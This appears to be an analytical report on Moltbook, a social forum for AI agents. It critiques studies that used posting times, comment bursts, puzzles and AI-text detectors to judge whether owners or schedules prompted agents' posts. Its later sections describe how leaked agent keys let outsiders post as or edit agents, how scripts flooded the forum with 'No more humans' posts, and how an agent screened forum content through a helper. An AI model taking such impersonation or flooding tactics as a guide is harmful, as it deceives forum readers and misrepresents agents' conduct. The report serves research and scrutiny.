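| 0.95 | 4.2 hours | 0.22 | Very regular |
| 0.90 | 4.4 hours | 0.32 | Regular |
| 0.75 | 5.3 hours | 0.50 | On the threshold |
| 0.50 | 8 hours | 0.71 | Mixed |
| 0.25 | 16 hours | 0.87 | Mixed |
| 0.10 | 40 hours | 0.95 | Mixed |

Every agent in the table keeps a perfect schedule without any prompting from its owner. Li checked the thresholds by moving them up and down by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, an agent would have to post on more than 84% of its visits to count as autonomous. With 0.6, it would have to post on more than 64%, which is still a lot for an agent that is free not to post. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a visit in which the agent "maybe comments on a post, maybe creates a new post, moves on". If that is about right, many fully scheduled agents are probably among the 29.9%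 in the middle.

The calculation also supports Li. Because the square root of $1-p$ is never more than 1, skipped visits alone would not, over a long record, push a scheduled agent into the group labelled human-influenced. Most of that 54.8% must have another cause. It could be owners, but several other things have the same effect.

### Eleven posts a day on a four-hour cycle

Li reports that accounts labelled autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, against 5.0 for those labelled human-influenced, and takes the higher output as a sign of automation. But a rate of 11.3 fits poorly with the schedule the method assumes. Li describes a cycle of four hours or more, which allows at most six visits a day, and the site's 30-minute wait between posts makes it unlikely that an agent would post twice in one visit.

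The 30-minute interval in the forum's file during the last days of Li's data doesn't resolve this either. An agent that visits 48 times a day and posts 11.3 times posts on about 24% of its visits, and the formula above gives a CoV of 0.87, well outside the autonomous range. To have a CoV below 0.5, an agent that follows the file would have to post between 4.5 and 6 times a day on the old interval, or more than 36 times a day on the new one. The median account labelled autonomous falls between these two ranges.

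There are several possible explanations. Some owners may have set up a job that ran every two hours. Some accounts may have been scripts. Others may have been short-lived, since an account that posts five times in half a day and then stops has a rate of ten posts a day. Li found that 474 of the 629 accounts labelled autonomous in the initial window did not post again in the days added later, which supports the last explanation, although Li doesn't explain how the daily rate was calculated. The 30-minute wait could also produce regular intervals by itself. If a person spends an afternoon posting through an agent as often as the site allows, the gaps will all be slightly more than half an hour.

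### Owners with regular habits

Owner-requested posts can also be regular. Suppose an owner tells her agent each morning at breakfast to post something, and the posts go up at 7:40, 8:05, 7:55, 8:20, 7:30 and 8:00 on six successive days. The gaps are all within an hour of 24 hours, and their CoV is 0.02, the same as for the invented account with the four-hour schedule, even though the owner requested every post.

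The breakfast owner could even prompt her agent three times a day. With posts at 8:00, 13:00 and 20:00, the gaps are 5, 7 and 12 hours, and the CoV is 0.37, still in the autonomous range. Li acknowledges that a sophisticated operator could imitate a heartbeat by prompting at set times, but argues that this would take sustained effort and reduce their flexibility. That is a reasonable point about deliberate deception, but the breakfast owner isn't trying to hide anything, and her regular timing takes no effort.

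The label also describes the whole account, while the question of who prompted a post concerns a single post. Suppose an agent makes eleven scheduled posts, one every four hours, and its owner requests an extra post that appears an hour after one of them. Nine of the gaps are then four hours, one is one hour and one is three hours. The CoV is 0.24, so Li would class the account as very regular. If the extra post were the one that people shared on X, the account's timing would wrongly suggest that it was scheduled.

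### Regular and irregular accounts are not equally informative

In a paper published in August 2026, the philosopher Holly Lewis accepts that regular timing is a useful sign of automation across a population, but argues that irregular timing doesn't rule automation out. Hardly anyone could post on the minute, every hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week, so Lewis holds that such a record can be conclusive evidence that a machine kept the time. An irregular record is weaker evidence, because it could come from a person or from a scheduled agent whose runs shifted because someone mentioned it or a laptop was closed.

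Lewis gives no numbers for the effect of such interruptions on the CoV, but a single one can be enough. Take an agent that posts exactly every four hours for about a week, except that its owner's laptop is off from Friday evening to Sunday evening. It has 29 gaps of four hours and one of 48. Without the weekend the CoV would be zero. With it, the CoV is 1.44, and Li would label the account human-influenced. Li's procedure drops gaps that are too short but has no upper limit, so one long silence can outweigh dozens of regular posts. (The forum's shutdown at the end of January left such a silence in the record of every account that posted both before and after it.)

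The forum's own change of interval can have the same effect. An agent that posted on every visit, for two days on the four-hour interval and then for one day on the 30-minute interval, would have 12 gaps of four hours and 48 of half an hour, giving a CoV of 1.17. It would be counted as human-influenced even though it had followed the file exactly. Few agents would really post at every half-hourly visit, but the example shows that a change in the standing instructions can look like a person's interference.

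Lewis's claim about regularity is right for the records Lewis has in mind, which are much more regular than Li's threshold requires. With a mean gap of four hours, a CoV of 0.5 means a standard deviation of two hours, which is what an account would have if its gaps alternated between two and six hours. An owner could produce that pattern without noticing, so a CoV just below 0.5 over five or six posts doesn't show whether a schedule or an owner prompted them. Lewis's description also includes posting around the clock, which is more useful than the CoV for identifying an owner who prompts posts at breakfast, because that owner never posts at four in the morning.

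Even a perfect rhythm only establishes the trigger and leaves the content source open.

### The most active accounts are irregular and automated

Zerhoudi and colleagues computed the same statistic and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took the 100 accounts with the most posts and comments among those active in the last two days of their data, which ended on 9 March. They classed a CoV of 0.7 or above as irregular, and 99 of the 100 accounts were well above that threshold.

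None of these accounts looks like a person typing. The median gap between actions was below four minutes for nearly all of them and below one minute for many. The busiest account had 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Across all 100 accounts, 26.1% of 545,833 gaps were shorter than one second. The researchers found far more very short gaps than random, independent decisions would produce (a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1). They describe the pattern as rapid bursts separated by idle periods, which is typical of software that works through a batch and then waits.

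This is good evidence that an irregular account can be automated. But the measure includes comments, which Li left out, and counting them can make a perfectly regular heartbeat look very irregular. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every 30 minutes and makes five comments two seconds apart. Four of every five gaps are two seconds and the fifth is almost half an hour, so the CoV is about 2, at the edge of Li's most irregular class. In general, $k$ quick actions per visit give a CoV of about $\sqrt{k-1}$. Li's decision to use only posts was therefore sensible.

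So Zerhoudi and colleagues' result does not show that Li misclassified any particular account. Their 100 accounts also came from the extreme end of the site, where scripts are likely to be common. Automated accounts may still be acting on an owner's request, because somebody may have told those agents, or written those scripts, to comment on everything. But readers of the 54.8% figure tend to infer from irregular timing that a person timed each action, and the study does show that this inference doesn't hold in general.

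### Two versions, five days apart

Li published a first version on 7 February, based on 91,792 posts, and a second on 12 February. The split changed a good deal.

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of posts | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Labelled autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| In between | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Labelled human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

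Li attributes the change to counting only posts and to covering a longer period, over which accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be. The longer period alone lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, and newly arrived accounts raised it by 4.6 points.

The higher minimum probably mattered too. An account with three posts has two gaps, $a$ and $b$, and its CoV is the difference between them divided by their sum. This can't exceed 1, so under the first version's rules an account with three posts could not have counted as human-influenced at all. If its posts had appeared at completely random moments, the CoV would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and half of such accounts would have counted as autonomous. With exactly five posts the proportion falls to about 20%. (With the other version of the standard deviation, the figures are 35% and 13%, and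 an account with three posts can reach 1.4.)

By this report's own calculations, some of the 15.3% could be accounts with no regular rhythm that happened to have four similar gaps. How many depends on how many accounts had barely five posts. Li doesn't report that number, but it was probably large, since 82% of accounts had fewer than five. Such chance matches quickly become rarer as records get longer, so a minimum of twenty posts would have made the autonomous group smaller but much more convincing.

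In the first version, Li looked for other signs of human involvement and reported that they agreed with the timing. The share of agents whose owner had an X account with no followers rose from 18.3% in the most regular class to 28.5% in the most irregular. A content score, based on a language model's ratings of features like promotional language and forced talk about being an AI, rose from 0.057 to 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. The relationships were weak. Cramér's V, which measures association between categories from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.11 for ownership. Li nevertheless considered the agreement strong evidence, arguing that timing classes that captured only random variation would not have been systematically related to content or owners.

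In the second version, Li found no significant relationship between timing and either content (Cramér's V = 0.04, P = 0.20) or ownership (V = 0.04, P = 0.42). Li now describes timing, content and ownership as separate dimensions of human involvement, each of them informative.

This has some merit, since a post's trigger and its content source can vary independently. But if agreement between the signals supported the timing method in the first version, of 7 February, the loss of that agreement in the second, of 12 February, counts against it. The second version's result is what random variation would produce, by the first version's argument.

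The content score may have a milder explanation. Li had no model ratings for the larger set of posts and matched keywords and phrases instead, a method Li concedes may be too crude to detect subtle differences. This explanation is harder to apply to ownership, because Li describes the same classification of owners' X accounts, by followers and by the form of the name, in both versions.

Some passages in the second version still read as if the signals agreed. Li sorted the posts into 158 clusters by topic, found that clusters dominated by human-influenced accounts sounded less natural on average (2.8 against 4.1 on a five-point scale), and calls this independent validation of the timing classes. But the first version has the same 158 clusters and the same averages for fewer than half as many posts, so Li probably never recalculated the figures. The second version also defends its thresholds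 on the grounds that "convergence patterns persisted", although it no longer finds convergence with content or ownership. In the author note, Li mentions "extreme time pressure", less than three weeks from data collection to manuscript, heavy use of AI coding tools, and possible remaining errors.

### The missing ground truth

The main limitation, which Li states directly, is that the study has no ground truth. Li did not know whether an owner had prompted the posts from any of the 9,838 accounts, so it is impossible to work out how often the method mistakes a scheduled agent for a prompted one or the reverse. Agreement with other signals could have partly made up for this, but it was lacking, so Li relies mainly on how different accounts returned after the shutdown. Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents have been prompted. Session logs from a modest number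 of willing owners would also provide ground truth.

Li mentions other limits. Accounts with fewer than five posts may differ systematically from the rest. Timing can't show whether an owner is manipulating the site, testing an agent or staging a performance. The data come from fourteen days on one platform, which had "largely wound down by February 6", according to Li's note.

This last point was wrong. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted almost 4.2 million posts up to 6 October, with about 10,000 new posts a day by the end. Li's data are about 5% of that total, all from the launch, when the number of active agents was near its peak and, for much of the period, the forum's file still included a request to visit every four hours.

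Li expects the principle to apply to other systems, arguing that automatic activity follows predictable patterns and human intervention disturbs them. But it might not hold even on Moltbook after March, when the routine gained an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed. An agent that follows that routine, visits every 30 minutes and posts about once a day has a 1 in 48 chance of posting on each visit. By the formula above, its CoV is 0.99, almost the same as for posts at random times.

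## The Moltbook shutdown as a test of the timing method

Li has no ground truth for the timing labels and relies on the shutdown to check them. The shutdown followed the discovery of the open database, which 404 Media reported on 31 January 2026. According to VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*, the site went offline temporarily for repairs and Moltbook reset every agent's account key. Li dates the restart to 3 February.

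Li treats the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can use somewhat like an experiment. It affected every account at about the same time, regardless of its owner's habits. If accounts labelled human-influenced came back at a different time from accounts labelled autonomous, that would suggest the labels reflected a real difference.

### What the labels predict

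A reset key stops scheduled and owner-run accounts alike. A scheduled agent still wakes up and sends its requests, but the server refuses them because the old key no longer identifies anyone. The owner has to notice, obtain a new key and install it. (An agent could perhaps register itself afresh, but it would then be a new account with no history.)

| Assumption | Who should return first |
|---|---|
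| The labels are right, every agent needs its owner to install a new key, and owners who prompt often notice sooner | Irregular accounts |
| The labels are right, and scheduled agents resume without help | Regular accounts |
| The labels have nothing to do with who prompts the posts | Neither; the mix is the same as in any other few hours |

Li makes both assumptions under which the labels are right. The introduction says regular accounts came back later because their operators had to notice the outage and log in again. A later passage explains a rise in autonomous accounts by saying that heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before their owners did. Together, these explanations fit either order of return, so neither order could have been evidence against the labels.

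Only the assumption that every owner had to act fits the reset as Li and VKTR describe it. That assumption predicts that irregular accounts return first, but partly for mundane reasons. Once the key works, an owner can request a post immediately, whereas a scheduled agent waits for its next visit and may not post then. Suppose the agent visits every four hours, posts on half of its visits, and gets its new key at a random point in the cycle. On average, the next visit is two hours away and skipped visits add another four, so the first post takes about six hours. An owner who has just installed a key will also want to check that it works, and the obvious way is to tell the agent to post something. The first post after the restart could therefore be owner-requested even if the agent had never needed prompting before.

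### Who posted in the first six hours

Li found that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The chi-square statistic was 551.76, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Li calls this result the strongest validation of the timing method but does not report how many early authors there were.

However, the 36.9% is out of date. In the same version of the paper, dated 12 February, 54.8% of accounts have irregular timing. The 36.9% evidently comes from Li's 7 February version, in which 2,877 of 7,807 accounts were irregular. Both versions give the same 87.7% and the same chi-square value, so Li seems not to have recalculated the comparison after changing the rules. With 54.8%, the difference would shrink from 51 percentage points to 33, unless the new rules also changed the 87.7%.

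A larger problem is that one long silence can make a regular account look irregular, and the shutdown put such a silence in the record of every account that posted on both sides of it. This report calculates the coefficient of variation (CoV) for an agent that posts exactly every $T$ hours, with $m$ ordinary gaps and one silence of $L$ hours:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sqrt{m}\,(L-T)}{mT+L}$$

With a four-hour cycle and a silence of 44 hours, which is the length Li gives, the results are as follows.

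| Ordinary four-hour gaps | CoV |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 1.51 |
| 24 | 1.40 |
| 48 | 1.17 |
| 72 | 1.02 |

The value stays above 1 for any number of ordinary gaps from 2 to 76. Seventy-six gaps take almost 13 days, and the data cover 14 days including the silence, which leaves no room for more. An agent that posted exactly every four hours and returned after the shutdown would therefore have counted as human-influenced, even if its owner only replaced the key.

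Many of the authors who posted soon after the restart were probably also active before the shutdown, so their records include the silence as a gap between posts. The overall figure also includes accounts that stopped posting before the shutdown or joined after it, and their records have no such gap. The early authors would therefore look more irregular than the rest even if the labels had nothing to do with prompting. How much of the difference this explains depends on how many of them had posted in January, which Li doesn't report. Frequent posters are also more likely to appear in any short period, so the same calculation for an ordinary six-hour period would have been a useful check.

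### Autonomous accounts before and after

Li also recalculated the labels within short windows of about three days.

| Window | Accounts labelled autonomous |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 2 February | 9.2% |
| 3 to 6 February | 47.9% |
| 7 to 10 February | 39.3% |

Li's explanation here is that heartbeat agents resumed before their owners. The 47.9% could be compatible with the result for the first six hours, since regular accounts might have appeared later in the window. But the explanation conflicts with that result, because seven-eighths of the first accounts to return were irregular.

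Short windows also make accounts more likely to be labelled autonomous. They leave out most long silences, and they contain fewer posts from each account, so more accounts look regular by chance. Li doesn't specify the minimum number of posts for the windows. Only 15.3% of accounts were labelled autonomous over the full fourteen days, so many accounts must have looked regular for three days but irregular over a longer period.

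That doesn't explain why the share was so low before the restart, since that window was just as short. Owners trying out something new over the launch weekend may well be part of the reason, in which case some of the change from 9.2% to 47.9% is real. But the forum had changed too. According to Li, the site didn't limit how fast accounts could post before the breach, while in early February it enforced a 30-minute wait. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that hard limits of this kind changed agents' behaviour immediately. A forced wait makes an account's timing more even, whoever prompts the posts. Moltbook also shortened the interval between visits on 5 February, in the middle of the second window.

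The earlier window is also poor because the site was offline for at least a third of it, according to the times in the paper. Most accounts had also barely started posting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), an analysis of the site's first three and a half days, counted about 400 posts on 29 January, about 7,400 on 30 January and 13,875 in total by 11:30 UTC on 31 January.

Li also found that 75.4% of the accounts labelled autonomous in the data up to 5 February posted nothing in the next five days, and suggests that many were experiments that their owners abandoned. This is likely, but the result does not support the timing labels, because there is no matching figure for accounts labelled human-influenced. Leaving was normal too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of accounts with at least five posts or comments had stopped before the last two days of their data, which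 ran to 9 March. An account that leaves early also never has a long gap in its record, so it is more likely to have been labelled autonomous.

### How long was the forum offline?

Li writes in the methods section that the forum went offline at about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at about 13:25 UTC on 3 February, a gap of "approximately 44 hours", but those times are almost 68 hours apart. The introduction dates the shutdown to 1 February, and 17:35 that day is 43 hours and 50 minutes before the restart, so the date in the methods section is probably wrong. The date matters because Li describes using the 31 January time to sort posts into "before" and "after". If the forum closed a day later, the comparison leaves out the last day before the shutdown, when activity was growing very fast.

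Other records don't fit either date. NHIMG, a security site, reports that Moltbook had secured the database by 01:00 UTC on 1 February. If either date were right, the forum should have been offline all day on 2 February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike of activity that day. *MoltNet* (2026) merges several collections of Moltbook data, four of which have data for 2 February. S1nth's post about the ship of Theseus is also from that day, and even Li's own data contain 101 comments made then by the four heaviest commenters.

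Some accounts seem to have been posting or commenting before the stated restart, perhaps because only part of the site was down, or because it came back and failed again. If they were, the six hours after 13:25 on 3 February were not the first six hours in which an agent could return, and the 87.7% describes who was posting that afternoon and evening.

### Subjects that faded after the restart

Li also used the shutdown to examine the subjects that had made Moltbook famous. Li searched posts and comments for keywords and compared how common each subject was before the breach and after the restart. One of the subjects was Crustafarianism, the lobster-themed religion from the first weekend.

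| Subject | Before | After, up to 10 February | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22-fold |
| "My human" | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93-fold |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88-fold |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | not given | not given | 2.48-fold |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55-fold |

In Li's interpretation, topics that owners had been pushing disappeared when owners had to repair their access, while topics that agents kept up on their own survived. Under the second version's rules, a topic that falls by more than half counts as probably seeded by people. Li therefore reclassified hostility to humans, which had been classed as mixed five days earlier, as human-driven.

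The phrase "my human" doesn't fit this reading well. It fell almost fourfold, the second-largest fall, yet Li attributes the phrase to a suggested topic in Moltbook's own skill.md. If a subject can fall that much for reasons unrelated to owners' effort, we can't identify owners' effort from the size of a fall.

Li attributes the drop in "my human" to the shutdown temporarily disrupting the file's suggestions. But the version Lewis read months later contained the same suggestion, so changed text could explain the drop only if Moltbook had removed the line around the restart and later put it back. Archived copies from early February could show whether it did. It is also uncertain how much the line mattered, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored soft guidance until it became an explicit step in the checklist they ran at each visit.

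The timing of the falls also suggests that the reset did not cause them. In the first version, whose data end on 5 February, Li reported a 3.05-fold fall for hostility to humans and a 2.47-fold fall for "my human". Both falls were considerably larger five days later. Secret languages had become slightly more common by 5 February (a ratio of 0.96), so their whole decline came later. If owners losing access had caused the falls, the subjects should have recovered, or at least stopped falling, as owners installed new keys.

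Fading novelty and a change in who was posting fit this gradual decline better. Li counted 37,130 accounts that first posted after the initial period, about two-thirds of all the accounts in the data. Their posts could reduce an old subject's share of the forum even if nobody stopped writing about it. Consciousness is the clearest example. Li found 9,955 posts and comments about it in the first ten days, and Li's second version has 14,783 for the full period. That is roughly 1,000 a day both before and after 5 February, although the subject's share of the forum fell by more than half.

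Li reports that greetings, personal updates and other casual content fell by 59.8% between the days before the breach and 3 to 5 February. This 2.5-fold fall is about the same as the one for consciousness and cryptocurrency over the longer period, although nobody has suggested that people had to stage the greetings.

Hostility to humans did fall further than anything else, and owners' effort might explain part of that. But if hostile posts made up the same share of the 13,875 posts that *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* counted, there were only about 60 of them, which a few busy accounts could have written. The keywords were also loose. They included "humans are" and "obsolete", so a post about obsolete software would have counted.

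### What a sound test would need

A better test would use the actual times of the outage and the reset, preferably from Moltbook's server. It would label accounts using only posts made before the outage, so that the silence could not affect the labels. The accounts had too little history for this at the January shutdown, because an agent on a four-hour cycle takes just over three days to make 20 posts and most accounts had existed for a day or two.

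The test should follow every labelled account, including those that never came back, and report what proportion of each group had returned after each hour. The mix of labels among the first accounts to return depends on how large each group was and how often its members posted. With logs from even a few dozen owners, researchers could check when each owner installed the new key and whether they requested the next post. A comparison of post subjects before and after the shutdown should use the same accounts in both periods, with daily counts and dated copies of the forum's files.

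An event that changes the schedule but not owners' access would be more informative than any shutdown. One occurred on 5 February, when Moltbook shortened its interval. Agents that followed the forum's file should have started posting at shorter intervals within hours, while owners' requests should have continued much as before. Li's data include several days before and after the change, so each account could be checked for this shift. The check would miss scheduled agents whose owners had set their own interval, but a change in an account's rhythm soon after 5 February's change would be good evidence that the forum's file was prompting its visits.

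## Posting speed, account keys and who wrote the text

The days or hours between an account's posts are uncertain evidence about who prompted them. Gaps of seconds between its comments can be much stronger evidence that software sent the comments, but they don't settle whether anyone asked for them. Reports about Moltbook often treated these gaps as if they settled both questions.

| How the post came about | Who wrote the text | What sent it | Did the owner ask for it? |
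|---|---|---|---|
| A heartbeat run produces a post | Model | Agent software | No |
| The owner writes "Post about whatever you want" | Model | Agent software | Yes |
| The owner gives the agent a finished text | Owner | Agent software | Yes |
| A person has a chatbot write a post and submits it with the key | Model | The person | No agent took part |
| A person types a post and submits it with the key | The person | The person | No agent took part |

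The first two rows differ only in the last column. Evidence about writing and sending can't separate them, however strong it is.

### Comments less than a second apart

Lewis used a public archive of 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments, which runs to 8 February 2026 and has timestamps finer than a second. The busiest agent Lewis studied closely was eudaemon_0, the campaigner for encrypted messaging. In eleven days it made 310 posts and 6,224 comments, an average of one comment every two and a half minutes. The gap between its comments was under five seconds 48% of the time and under one second 19% of the time. On 30 January it posted two comments, 704 and 763 characters long, less than a thousandth of a second apart. Someone typing 80 words a minute would need almost two minutes to write the longer one.

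Ronin, an agent that wrote mainly about memory and file management, was less prolific. It made 32 posts and 490 comments in just under nine days. A keen person could manage that rate of about 60 items a day, so the gaps between items are better evidence of automated posting. Of the 521 gaps, 225 were under five seconds, including 34 under one second. On eleven occasions Ronin published three or more items within two seconds.

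Volume alone is weaker evidence. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) examined posts over 15 days, during which the busiest account made 6,384 posts, about one every three and a half minutes. The paper describes the distribution of posts as consistent with substantial automation, but it did not independently check that the accounts were non-human.

An agent could easily produce bursts like Ronin's. A model can return several tool calls at once, and the software then runs them together or in quick succession. The model may have taken a minute to write the comments, but the timestamps show only when they reached the forum.

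For the same reason, a short gap does not by itself show who wrote the text. A person could write ten comments over an afternoon and have a script send them all at once. Replies are more informative, because nobody can answer a comment before it exists. Lewis's best example is void_watcher, an agent that posted long essays on science and religion. On 31 January, three agents commented on one of its posts between 05:42:37 and 05:43:23 UTC. It posted three replies within 1.1 seconds of each other, starting at 05:46:03, each written for the comment it answered.

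Lewis argues that nobody could have written these replies in advance or typed them in 1.1 seconds. But a person had nearly three minutes after the last comment, and could have typed short replies or had a chatbot write them, then held them for a script to send. That would be odd even once, and someone would have had to do something like it thousands of times to produce eudaemon_0's record. So it is very likely that a model wrote most of these comments and that software sent them.

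This evidence covers comments, but the public argument was mostly about posts. Lewis acknowledges that timing cannot show that void_watcher's essays or Dominus's early post about consciousness were automated. After the forum introduced its 30-minute wait between posts, no account could post in bursts. An account whose comments look automated probably has machine-written posts too, but an owner could leave the comments to the agent and write the most prominent posts himself.

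### The same burst after an owner's message

Suppose an owner writes to her agent at nine in the evening, "Catch up on your Moltbook replies." The agent reads twelve comments, the model writes twelve replies, and the software posts them within two seconds. The next morning a heartbeat wakes the agent, and it answers eight new comments just as quickly. Both bursts look the same on the forum because Moltbook never receives the owner's message that started the first one.

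Lewis says that the timing of the three agents studied most closely rules out "human puppeteering". That is right if puppeteering means typing the comments, but the timing doesn't support Lewis's description of the texts as "unprompted". S1nth, for one, wrote that its owner had told it to post. Who started the run matters less for Lewis's main question, which is whether agents describe their own files and limits and reason from them.

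No owner asked for 6,224 comments one by one. But an owner could have given a few broad orders each day, which would make the comments owner-requested, or written one line in a file telling the agent to answer everything, which would make them scheduled. Knowing when the bursts began would help to decide between these, since an owner has to sleep, but an order given at bedtime can keep an agent working all night.

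### 131,399 comments from four accounts

Four other accounts commented at machine speed, and people probably directed them. In Li's first dataset, which ran to 5 February, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone made 131,399 of the 405,707 comments, or 32.4%. EnronEnjoyer alone made 46,074.

Two or more of the four accounts commented on the same post 877 times. The median interval between their comments on these posts was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the intervals were under a minute. Of the 118,455 comments with a usable timestamp, 118,199 date from 5 February, an average of 1.4 per second over the whole day. Between 97% and 99% of the posts the accounts chose had fewer than ten upvotes, and they commented an average of about 12 minutes after a post went up, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

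Four unconnected agents would be very unlikely to all do this on the same day. Moltbook shortened its visiting interval on 5 February, but even an agent that woke every 30 minutes would have had to make hundreds of comments per visit to keep up. More plausibly, someone ran a program that went through new posts and commented from each account in turn.

Li measured how similar in meaning each account's comments were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The four accounts' comments averaged 0.157, against 0.258 for ordinary accounts, so they were more varied than usual. This counts against Li's earlier claim that the evidence establishes a single human controller. Li concludes that there may have been several operators, or one operation using many different prompts.

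The test is weak evidence against a single operator, because one person with a good set of prompts can produce varied text. Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. A single source of text for all four accounts would produce that result, but so might any four accounts that commented on everything.

The 32.4% needs context because the four accounts' comments are only about 3.4% of the 3.86 million that Li counted on the forum over the full fourteen days. Li reports that their share fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after 5 February, which the abstract credits to action by the platform. But Li collected comments differently after that date, concentrating on posts that had at least 20 comments. Accounts that preferred obscure posts would have been easier to miss, so the change in method may explain some of the fall.

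Whether these comments count as owner-requested, scheduled or neither depends on facts the forum doesn't record. If four agents had orders to comment on every new post, the comments are owner-requested or scheduled. If a script posted a model's output using four keys, no agent made the comments. In both cases, citing them as something agents chose to do would be a mistake.

A cruder operation shows how easily this mistake could happen. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs describes two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, that made 7,179 posts in two campaigns on 31 January. In one minute, at 16:06 UTC, Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts. The text included the words "AI Agents United" and "No more humans". Someone who saw one of these posts in a screenshot could have taken it for an agent's hostility to people, but 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both accounts. (The last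 of the posts appeared at 20:53 UTC, further evidence that the forum did not close at 17:35 that day.)

### Posting with a key and no agent

The security firm Wiz explains in *Hacking Moltbook*, its report on the forum's open database, that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Huamani (2026) reported on 6 February in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI on the site.

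The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the open database independently of Wiz, and 404 Media based its report on his discovery. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media checked the database itself and confirmed that the agents' keys were accessible. Wiz found about 1.5 million keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Because agents can talk privately, one can ask another for a post without the request appearing on a public page.

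Wiz also found that outsiders could edit published posts, and tested this by altering one. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44 UTC on 1 February, but any keys already copied would have worked until the reset.

A post from the first four days may therefore have come from someone other than the agent named on it, and its present wording may not be the original. In July Lewis compared archived posts with the live site and found them unchanged. But if the archive's copies of the January posts date from after the repair, which seems likely, this check would not reveal an edit made in January. Large-scale tampering is possible, but the only edit Wiz describes is its own test. The owner's session log would help verify a particular post, because it should contain the text the agent submitted.

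Wiz's most quoted finding was that the database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, or about 88 per person. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Fortune (2026) wrote that this alone could undermine the myth admirers had built around the site.

The ratio is strong evidence that the figure of 1.5 million was inflated, but poor evidence about who wrote the posts. Wiz notes that anyone could register huge numbers of accounts with a simple program, so a few people could have created most of them. Many accounts also had no verified owner, which makes 88 per person a misleading average. Only about 56,000 accounts appear as authors in Li's data, which include every public post up to 10 February, so at least 96% of the claimed agents had published no posts by then.

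Owning a fleet of agents also doesn't show that a person prompted their posts. Someone with fifty OpenClaw agents could leave them all on the default heartbeat and never message them. The agents' posts would be scheduled, just like those of an agent whose owner has only one.

### What Moltbook's puzzle proves

People often call Moltbook's arithmetic puzzle a reverse CAPTCHA because it is meant to let programs in and keep people out. The account has only a short time to answer, which favours a language model. 10a Labs dates the puzzle to early February rather than 25 February, so Moltbook may have started with a looser version.

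Solving the puzzle shows that whoever held the key could produce the right answer in time, usually with a model's help, but not that a model wrote the post. 10a Labs points out that people can solve the puzzle by hand or pass it to a language model. A person could therefore write a manifesto, have a chatbot solve the puzzle, and publish under an agent's name.

Failing a verification challenge doesn't prove that a person was posting either. Moltbook suspended eudaemon_0 for failing one, although few accounts have better evidence of automation, and reinstated it after a brief period. Lewis finds a likely explanation in eudaemon_0's own security advice, which was to have a separate helper agent with no access to keys read the forum and pass on only a summary. An agent that worked this way could not answer a challenge that arrived in the forum's content.

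The puzzle may still be useful against spam. Hackerclaw's flood came before the puzzle, and 4,999 posts would now require 4,999 answers. A script connected to a model could supply them, but it would be slower and cost more. The puzzle can't show what prompted a post, because an agent solves it the same way whether a heartbeat or the owner's message started the run.

### AI-text detectors

A detector estimates from the wording alone whether a person or a model wrote a text. For *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, GPTZero, a company that sells a detector, collected posts from the forum in a single crawl and ran an excerpt from each through its tool, which labelled the excerpt as AI, human or mixed. GPTZero concluded that the forum was mostly AI-generated, but that the few posts written by people drew a disproportionate share of the conversation.

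GPTZero could not have calculated an error rate from these posts, because a crawl of the public site does not show who wrote them. The error rate matters because the finding rests on a small group. Suppose models wrote 124 of the 134 posts and the detector labelled 5% of those as human. About six AI posts would then join the ten that people wrote, and more than a third of the "human" group would be mistakes. If the detector also tended to make mistakes on unusual or lively posts, those mistakes alone could make "human" posts look more popular.

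GPTZero also suggests that the posts that drew attention may come from people using ChatGPT to sound like AI. People may well have done this, but it doesn't explain the detector's results, because a good detector would label text written by ChatGPT as AI text whoever asked for it.

There are better measurements for detectors on other kinds of writing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors, and one of them, Pangram, mistook none of 495 human-written passages for AI writing. The passages included blog posts, fiction and scientific writing. The true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 0.6%, which is very low. The result can't simply be applied to GPTZero's study, because Pangram is a trained classifier, whereas GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies across the text. A forum full of agents' jargon is also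 a different test from fiction or blog posts.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit, where most posts presumably come from people. It matched communities on the two sites by subject, measured differences in their language, and trained classifiers to tell which site a text came from. The paper cautions that such a classifier distinguishes Moltbook from Reddit in these communities and is not a general detector of AI text. The classifier could succeed by recognising writing habits common on Moltbook, including those of the people who post there.

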